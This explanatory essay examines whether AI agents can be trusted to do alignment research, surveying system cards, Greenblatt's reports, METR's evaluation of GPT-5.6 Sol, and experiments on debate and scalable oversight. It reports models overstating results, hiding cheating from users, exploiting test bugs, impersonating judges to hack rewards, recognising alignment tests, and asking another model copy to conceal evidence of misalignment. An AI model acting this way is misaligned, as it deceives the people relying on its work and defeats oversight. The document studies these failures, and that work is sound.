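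Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flaws in code unreported. Opus 4.8 also did the research in the second Anthropic study and wrote the papers that Africa and Nguyen rejected. Anthropic gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers, and labels two as fabrication and three as ignored correction. Anthropic was also concerned that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, though the effect on behaviour seemed modest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties".

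OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, behaved differently. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that it often left its cheating out of the summaries it wrote for users, while calling the same behaviour cheating in its private reasoning. In one incident from OpenAI's card, the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been "computed and verified" when the work had not been done. Such a claim may go unnoticed until somebody repeats the calculation, whereas a false claim that code works is usually exposed when somebody runs the code.

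The developers chose which of these results to publish. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Opus 4.8 itself, and OpenAI published Apollo's result in a card that OpenAI wrote. To their credit, both companies published unflattering numbers. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 appeared slightly more misaligned than earlier models in most categories on coding work from inside the company, though OpenAI found nothing severe.

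### Overselling on long and difficult tasks

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the cards make the models sound better than they are. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, he describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often leaving them to work alone for long periods on tasks that are hard to check. He found that they overstated their results, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

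Several of Greenblatt's examples are ordinary. He asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it at various points. The model added new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model presented keeping the old versions as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the restructuring, it said it hadn't. Another agent ran a script to set up new machines, saw error messages showing that the script had failed, but still told him the job was done.

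A third case is closer to delegated research. Greenblatt ran several agents in parallel to raise a score, then asked another model to merge their approaches and describe how they differed. One approach scored so well because it was blatantly cheating. The merging model had detected this and reported it immediately when asked, but it had not reported it unprompted, so Greenblatt wasted time tuning a mixture that included the cheat.

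These examples suggest that people can easily uncover such problems by asking the model, provided they know what to ask. Greenblatt says that the models usually answer direct questions honestly, and he has not seen Anthropic's models tell a clear, obviously intentional lie. He once had agents build a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. When he asked a model for a sample, it showed him some neatly formatted questions and mentioned no problem. It spotted the flaw at once when he asked whether there were any issues.

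Greenblatt also tried using other AI agents as reviewers. They helped, but the workers' write-ups often misled them, occasionally even when he had told the reviewers exactly which kind of cheating to look for. Runs in which workers cheated achieved less but looked better, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to real progress. Workers that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to more lenient reviews. Greenblatt required one agent to declare that it had completed a checklist before it could stop, and it sometimes declared this falsely. By tailoring his prompts and reviews to each fault, he eliminated roughly 80 per cent of one problem and half of a related one.

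Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less well when the agents had already used periodic reviews to steer it. Greenblatt suspects that work shaped to satisfy one reviewer tends to satisfy similar reviewers too. Similarly, Wong and colleagues found that judges lost accuracy even when they had played no part in training.

This is one person's experience, and he gives few counts. On some kinds of task he saw cheating well over half the time, but he doesn't know how widely that applies. He says his way of working probably makes these faults more common, and he expects far fewer in ordinary programming where a person follows each step. He often can't tell whether a model was misbehaving or wasn't capable enough.

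Other users describe similar behaviour in the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. One programmer writes that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke something and then claimed, without checking, that the failing test had already been failing. Another reader quotes Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a theoretical physics paper with Claude's help. Schwartz found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. After a few days of corrections, Claude could find no more mistakes when he asked it to look. He then discovered that it had left one source of uncertainty out of a plot because it seemed too large, and had smoothed the curve to make it look nicer. He concluded that he had to check every step himself.

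Asking didn't work in Schwartz's case. The plot had looked great, and it took a specialist to see that anything was wrong. The thread shows that these experiences aren't limited to Greenblatt's set-up or to code, but it can't show how common they are, because people who had no such trouble had less reason to comment.

### Whether the overselling is strategic

An employee of an AI laboratory replied to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, accepting that the faults are real and more common than they had believed, but arguing that the post left out some good news. Some researchers had expected models this capable to pursue harmful goals across many situations, or to subvert their training and pre-release tests. The employee saw no sign of this in current models, and thought the models' overselling came from habits learned in training, which are easier to detect and less adversarial than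 a plan would be.

Greenblatt mostly agrees about the habits. He is less impressed by the apparent absence of scheming, because he had thought there was only about a 2 per cent chance of it in models at about this level. He was surprised that companies released models that cheat so visibly, because he had expected them to train this behaviour out fairly easily.

Greenblatt and his critic both describe systems that are not scheming, and for the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, this agreement matters more than the dispute. Like Greenblatt, the critic doesn't think current models are aligned enough to automate alignment research. But the critic thinks models able to do the research may arrive before the more frightening kinds of misalignment, and therefore wants more people to work on automating it.

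Greenblatt gives about a 70 per cent chance that within a year these faults will be greatly reduced on tasks like his, adjusted for what the newer models can do, and about a 45 per cent chance that they will be almost gone. Companies have a reason to fix them, because they lose money when a coding agent claims to have finished and hasn't. But he thinks similar faults will very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the answer. A company could make its agents reliable at capabilities research by collecting better training data for that work alone, which might hardly improve their safety research.

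One commenter replied that much of what is hard to check now will be easier to check later. Nobody can grade a strategy memo on the day it arrives, but six months later people can check whether its predictions came true, and developers could train models on the results. This would help with a good deal of research planning, but it would help least with safety assessments, because developers would find out whether a system was safe to release only after releasing it.

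### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

In June 2026, cheating interfered with an attempt to measure a model's capabilities. METR normally reports a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task it would complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR estimates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day and recording how consistently it completes each one.

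METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task rules out. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. On another, the model extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

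Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

An invented example shows why the choice of rule can matter so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30 per cent of the time and its horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is longer than 16 hours. If the four cheating attempts are excluded, the model succeeds on three of the remaining six and its horizon is exactly 16 hours.

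None of the rules is obviously right, because METR wants to know what the model could have done without cheating, and a model that steals the answer may or may not have been able to work it out. Discarding those attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement, so it assessed risk using the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This seems reasonable, but some of the evidence came from OpenAI, whose model METR was testing, and the trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it. Without a usable score, experts had to weigh indirect evidence, which is the kind of task that Bowkis and colleagues call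 fuzzy.

OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. Still, independent observers agreed to some extent, since METR saw the cheating in its own tests and OpenAI had told it of similar incidents inside the company. OpenAI also lists the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research among the outside testers of GPT-5.6.

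According to METR, in some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. These incidents weaken the laboratory employee's claim, made two months earlier, that current models don't take strategic steps to cover up their mistakes.

METR nevertheless found the evidence reassuring overall. The model misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and OpenAI had not trained it to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. METR argues that if OpenAI could catch these faults, it would probably have caught worse ones too. METR also says it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

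Falling rates of cheating, including those in Anthropic's cards, are hard to interpret. A model that cheats less on impossible tasks may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test. In 22.1 per cent of Apollo's samples, GPT-5.5's output included a statement that it might be in an alignment test, up from 17.3 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.4. A drop in cheating would be more convincing if it also appeared in ordinary work that showed no sign of being scored. METR says that outsiders can't settle the question with tests before release, because doing so takes deep access to a company's internal systems.

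Another reason Greenblatt distrusts the trend is that models misbehave most at the edge of their abilities. A fixed set of tasks gets easier for each new model, so the cheating rate on those tasks would fall even if newer models were just as inclined to cheat. Impossible tasks avoid part of this problem because they stay impossible however capable the model is.

### Models and staff as judges of AI progress

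Companies also use AI to assess their AI, as Anthropic did when it had Claude models rate Claude's share of the company's research. One model investigated each task and another graded it, so the grader could catch an isolated mistake by the investigator. But both may tend to accept what other Claude models write about their own work, as Greenblatt saw his reviewers do. If an agent's records overstate what it completed and the raters accept them, the index will overstate how much Claude leads. Nobody has shown that this happened. METR's outside assessment of Anthropic doesn't confirm the ratings, because it estimated the pace of improvement rather than Claude's share of the research.

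Anthropic also had Claude review the alignment assessment of Opus 4.8. The assessment included outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Andon Labs, so it didn't depend on Claude alone.

OpenAI tests whether models can do part of alignment research by asking them to find the causes of real bugs in its past research experiments. The evaluation includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour, or a faulty training environment, without any hint about what to look for. OpenAI's researchers already know the answers, so they can see what a model misses. GPT-5.5's median score on the whole evaluation was 50.5 per cent, barely higher than GPT-5.4's. OpenAI also found that the model was less reliable on the bugs that had taken its researchers longest to solve.

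People's impressions can become safety evidence too. Bowkis and colleagues note that in the early stages of automation, a safety assessment might consist of surveys of research staff instead of a written document, and they cite Anthropic as an example. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 includes, as part of its main evidence about behaviour, informal reports from people who tried the model before release, along with automated monitoring and audits. These people have used the model for real work, and Greenblatt thinks it is somewhat harder for a company to overfit to their impressions than to a benchmark.

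When a model's reports overstate what it has achieved, they distort the impressions that surveys of its users record. Greenblatt describes repeatedly feeling that a project was going well and later realising that the model had achieved much less than it seemed. If he had been surveyed in between, he would have reported that the project was going well. Surveying more people would average out differences in mood, but not an error that the model's reports had caused in all of them.

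Staff may also use the models in ways that rarely trigger the faults. The laboratory employee who answered Greenblatt thought that Greenblatt's long autonomous runs produced more misbehaviour than most uses the employee had seen. Automated alignment research would be more like those runs than like a programmer working alongside an assistant, so an accurate survey of programmers could still give the wrong impression of how agents will behave as researchers.

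Anthropic's employees reported a far larger gain in their own productivity than METR found in the company's rate of progress. Both could be right, because experiments also need computing power and time to run, and writing code faster doesn't reduce either. A more direct check would be to ask staff how much of a long task an agent had completed, then have them review the work and answer again.

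## Tests of methods meant to improve judgment

Reviewing an agent's work a second time can correct a rushed impression, but it does little for judgments that people get wrong however long they look. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for such judgments. One is scalable oversight, which uses methods, often involving AI, that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. The other is generalisation, which means training agents on questions whose answers people can check and relying on the agents' skill and honesty to carry over to questions they can't check.

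### How AI could help people judge

The best-known methods of scalable oversight are amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate. Researchers proposed all three in 2018, and each replaces a hard judgment with easier ones.

In amplification, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. Developers train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly. The person then uses copies of the new assistant on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

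Recursive reward modelling starts with a task people can evaluate alone, such as spotting errors in a statistical analysis. Developers train a reward model on people's ratings and use it to train an assistant for that task. People then evaluate something harder, perhaps a whole paper, with the assistant's help. Developers use these new ratings to train the next reward model and, with it, the next assistant.

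In debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. If developers use debate for training, they reward each copy for winning. They hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, which would make honesty the best way to win.

Suppose a company has trained a model to admit its mistakes. On 1,000 test tasks that the model got wrong, it admitted the mistake 600 times before the training and 900 times afterwards. Debater A claims the training made the model more honest. Debater B replies that the model only learned to recognise tests. According to B, 800 of the tasks contained obvious signs of a test, and on the other 200 the number of admissions rose only from 120 to 124. The judge can confirm this by counting. A answers that the 200 tasks were harder, so the model didn't notice its mistakes and had nothing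 to admit. B cites 50 transcripts in which the model's written reasoning mentions the mistake but its final reply leaves it out. The judge reads five at random and finds that B described them correctly. The judge can now reject A's claim without reading the records of all 1,000 tasks.

Debate works only if a debater can find the flaw in its opponent's argument. A dishonest debater might build an argument with so many steps that its opponent knows something is wrong but can't say where. Theorists call this an obfuscated argument. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a variant of debate to reduce the risk.

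### Debates judged by people

Experimenters usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong about half the time. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. The advisers and debaters, which the judges could question, were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources.

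A single adviser was most harmful when it argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. About half of those judges changed their minds. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with one adviser.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar science and technology, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each question had two possible answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both, in three short turns each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic, so accuracy before the debates could be below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

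| Judges and form of help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate and majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate and vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

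Debate helped in both studies, and a single adviser did not. But individual judges in the newer study were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time after a debate. More than half of their gain could have come from simply doubting their original beliefs, because guessing at random would have given them a score of 50 per cent. Debate judges also started about ten points lower than people who heard one adviser, so they had more room to improve.

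Voting seems an easy way to improve judgment, but discussing the question afterwards did not raise accuracy (63.0 per cent before discussion and 62.2 per cent after). Judges who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges. A company could therefore send less confident verdicts back for further checking, though confident judges were still wrong about a quarter of the time.

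Debate easily outperforms an adviser that is wrong half the time, but in practice reviewers will more often see the answer that a generally reliable model favours. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation by telling people that a model was correct most of the time but not always. In one study, 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75 per cent of them. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but did not improve accuracy overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

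Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people who consulted a model did better than either people or the model alone. They suspect that participants often gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions with four options each, a person who knows 40 answers and guesses the rest scores about 55. A model gets 70 right, including 45 of the 60 that the person doesn't know. If the person defers to the model on those 60, they score 85 together without the person evaluating any of the model's arguments. The benefit disappears once the model knows everything the person knows, which is when people most need to be able to judge it.

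What reviewers see also affects their judgment. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI-written text. The assistant improved their accuracy, but people relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Reports on a new system's safety, by contrast, normally open with their conclusions.

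### Debates judged by weaker models

People are too slow to judge every answer in a training run, so developers would want a weaker model to judge most debates. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The stronger models began with far higher accuracy than the human judges, so they had less to gain.

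When a panel consisted of copies of one model, members in the minority were also more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The researchers instructed some of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true belief about each debate's topic and the others a false one, then had them discuss the debate. Copies in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. On panels of different models, the rates were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. This supports the worry that copies of one model don't provide independent opinions.

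Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their version of debate, one model proposes an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges the answer. The researchers compared this with letting the proposer defend its answer unopposed. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in those pairings.

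Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate did not help, critic and judge were about equally good, and once a critic had spoken, judges checked much less for themselves and summarised the criticism as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test both conditions before relying on a debate. It could also save money by using a single critique, which worked as well as a longer exchange.

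These experiments did not train the debaters. Training them to win is a harder test, because a model learns to exploit its judge through training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. One model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. A weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was right, and Bob's reward rose as Alice's fell. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

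Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth about as closely as at the start, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 per cent. Her peak was 72.6 per cent without Bob and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those two methods. The stable accuracy matters more than the two-point higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

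Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited him to between 50 and 150 words. Such a short limit may also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will hack the judge unless something restrains them. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob began inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply restored much of the lost accuracy, though her replies included shouting in capital letters.

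A further experiment rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whether or not Alice was correct. Bob improved slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately in a separate test. An AI therefore has to be able to convince the judge as well as recognise the truth. These experiments were all in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when answers cannot be verified.

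### What these methods leave to judgment

In the example of the model that admits its mistakes, the debate ended with facts the judge could check, but the company still has to decide what those facts imply. In the transcripts that B cited, the model noticed its mistakes and left them out of its replies. The company can't tell from any transcript whether the model will also leave out evidence when helping to assess its successor.

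Bowkis and colleagues raise this as a general objection to scalable oversight. Existing methods rely on a person to judge each smaller question clearly and correctly. In a safety assessment, one of those questions might be how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model is to the large model awaiting release. Experts can disagree about that as much as about the original question. Breaking up the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

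Their other objection is about combining the answers. Debate works most naturally on deductive arguments, which prove their conclusions if every step is sound and fail if any step is false. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities whose uncertainties are correlated. If ten papers share a doubtful assumption, a judge could approve each one separately and still be badly overconfident about the overall conclusion.

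A good critic could point out the shared assumption, which would improve on reviewing the papers one by one. The judge would still have to estimate how likely the assumption is to be false and how much of the evidence depends on it. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that no existing protocol handles this problem satisfactorily. They propose testing how well agents forecast sets of related events, which would show whether agents can combine dependent evidence on questions whose answers eventually become known.

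### Training on questions that people can check

With generalisation, people don't have to judge the hardest work. Developers would train the AI on a task that resembles the real one but has known answers. For example, they might want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of honesty tests that people have already run, hoping it learns what makes models honest or dishonest.

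An agent that learns to predict test results can also learn the tests' faults. If a test rewards a model for sounding honest, whether or not it is honest, an agent could predict every result correctly and design new experiments with the same fault. Bowkis and colleagues also caution that when models trained on coding and mathematics write well, this doesn't show that their skill has spread to questions people judge badly. People can judge writing reliably, so developers can train for it directly.

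The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer makes a more optimistic case in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). By "passing the buck" he means the point at which AI agents do most of a company's AI research and human oversight has little effect on safety. He thinks developers could justify this if the agents were at least as capable and trustworthy as the human experts they replaced.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, asked in the comments how people who can't recognise good alignment research could train an AI to produce it. He imagined an organisation with a mistaken forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. It runs essay contests to find its errors, but the judges always give the prize to whoever reassures them most. An AI trained on the judges' decisions would learn to reassure them.

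Clymer agreed that training an AI to say what people want to hear would fail. To illustrate an alternative, he described an AI that faithfully simulates a top researcher working for three months. Many copies of it would build and check a simulation of the same researcher working for six months, which would build one for twelve, and so on up to decades. Each step would require only a small extension of what the previous system could do.

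Small errors could still accumulate. Eight doublings turn three months into 64 years. If each doubling had an independent 95 per cent chance of preserving the researcher's good judgment, all eight would succeed only 66 per cent of the time. Clymer answers that faithful simulations would watch for such drift, and that a varied group of them could notice and repair one another's faults. This would help with faults that differ between the copies but not with a mistake they all inherited from the original researcher. Another commenter objected that some thinking must be done in sequence, so many three-month researchers can't in general replace one who works for six months.

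Clymer expects developers to train agents mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then fine-tune them on harder questions with some scalable oversight, instead of using this scheme. He would pay particular attention to how an agent changes its mind. If the agent responds to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do, and isn't secretly working against its makers, he would expect its conclusions after a long period of work to be about as good as those people's would have been.

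Checking how an agent handles evidence is useful because reviewers who can't tell whether a theory of honesty is right may still see that the agent ignored an experiment that contradicted it. But they can only do this with evidence they understand, and the conclusions that matter might depend on evidence they don't. One commenter compared the problem to putting a kind and well-behaved musician in charge of the economy. The musician could make terrible decisions without ever having faked kindness, because the new job takes different skills. Clymer replied that developers must separately show that the agents are as skilled as top human experts, so they would still need a way to test skill on the hard questions.

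### What could count as evidence of transfer

People can't directly measure whether a skill has carried over to hard-to-supervise questions, because they can't reliably mark the answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result or improve their judgment of the real task, perhaps through scalable oversight. If they choose the second option, they still need the methods that generalisation was supposed to make unnecessary.

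Testers can get indirect evidence from finished research that the agent hasn't seen. Suppose a model's training data ends in January, and in June a research team publishes an experiment that overturned the team's own theory. Testers could give the model the team's notes, code and meeting records up to March, then ask it to interpret the early results and choose the next experiment. They would compare its choices with what the team eventually found and with the choices of people given the same records. Older models could be tested on more projects, because more research has appeared since their training data ended.

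Tests based on research questions with published answers have an advantage over exam questions because they pose the difficulties of real research. However, they are probably biased towards questions that are easier to check, since they use ones that produced a clear answer within a few months. Some published answers will also be wrong, and an agent that correctly disagreed with them would lose marks. A good result would be stronger evidence of good judgment in choosing experiments than in deciding whether a whole research programme has missed something.

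Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using questions whose answers experts can judge but non-experts can't. Non-experts would train or supervise the agent, and experts would grade the results. Carlsmith's proposal to train on one level of difficulty and test on the next has the same structure. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers wrote down in advance how far they expected a skill to carry over, and their predictions proved correct across several subjects.

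In the debates about unfamiliar science, Carro and colleagues asked some people about a related question that the debate hadn't covered, to see whether the correction carried over to it. These people were right 58.4 per cent of the time, almost the same as people asked about the debated question, but the result wasn't reliably better than guessing. Transfer was hard to establish here even though both questions were about the same technology and had known answers, so establishing it for an unanswered question about a future system will take much more evidence.

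### Making research easier to inspect

Other proposals aim to give reviewers less to judge or clearer material. One requires researchers to describe their methods before they see any results, so that they can't adjust the question to fit the answer. Anthropic imposed this rule on every attempt in its study of ten alignment failures, so the study can't show how much difference the rule made. The rule would have exposed the kind of after-the-fact choice that David Africa suspected in the paper on personas, but an agent can still choose a bad method beforehand and follow it.

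Developers can also train for legibility by rewarding work that a weaker reader can follow. In the prover-verifier games that Elasky and colleagues describe, a model learns to write solutions that a small verifier can evaluate. They point out that this optimises for clear reasoning rather than true conclusions. Neat formatting does not guarantee clarity. When Kenton and colleagues required Alice to set out her solutions in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower than without the requirement and then fell quickly. They speculate that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

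Bowkis and colleagues propose "compactification" for a literature too large to read. An agent studies all of the research and writes a few new papers meant to carry as much of its information as possible. A second agent reads only the new papers and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the first agent scores higher when those predictions are more accurate. People can then examine a handful of papers closely instead of skimming thousands. Because the score measures faithfulness to the originals, a mistake the originals share should survive in the new papers, though people might have time to notice it there. Bowkis and colleagues list this as an idea for future work and report no test of it.

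Clymer would keep the long report but make it possible to check in pieces. Every claim would state its assumptions, and each assumption would have its own supporting evidence, so that a reviewer could assess any part without reading the rest. If 5 per cent of 1,000 steps are faulty, a reviewer who checks 50 at random has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one fault. If a single crucial step is faulty, the chance is 5 per cent. Sampling therefore works well for detecting generally careless work but poorly for finding a rare mistake on which everything depends. It would also miss errors in how sound pieces fit together.

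Clymer would test any review process with a red team that plants errors in the research for reviewers to find, as would Bowkis and colleagues. This gives a detection rate, which can be used to estimate roughly how many real errors remain. Suppose a red team plants 50 errors and the reviewers find 40 of them, along with eight errors that nobody planted. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the eight are about 80 per cent of the real total, and about two remain. Training the AI for approval makes that assumption doubtful, so two could be a large underestimate. A red team can make planted errors closer to real ones in difficulty by training an agent to hide errors from those particular reviewers, and it can at least show that a process is too weak to rely on.

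### Slowing down to gain time for checking

All these measures take human time. Clymer imagines a researcher responsible for agents that complete 10,000 four-hour tasks every day, and says this person would be a rubber stamp. If a proper check took half an hour per task, checking all of them would require 625 reviewers working eight-hour days. If the agents completed a tenth as many tasks a day, it would require 63 reviewers, a team that a large laboratory could plausibly assemble.

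Slowing capabilities research would also give people more time to learn which review methods work before relying on them. Carlsmith favours such restraint partly because even a company with an alignment MVP could run out of time to use it. A very long pause would allow time for slower approaches, such as enhancing human researchers or emulating human brains on computers. He thinks these might produce better researchers who have human values by default, whereas developers have to instil such values in an AI.

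The main objection, which Carlsmith shares, is that a lot of restraint may be impossible to achieve. A company that slows down alone can lose its lead to a less careful one, and a sustained global pause would require governments and competitors to agree to it and comply.

Even a short delay could be valuable if people can trust the agents' work. Clymer roughly estimates that agents working ten times as fast as people could do five years of research in six months. Until people can trust that research, the six months would be better spent measuring how often reviewers approve work that is wrong.
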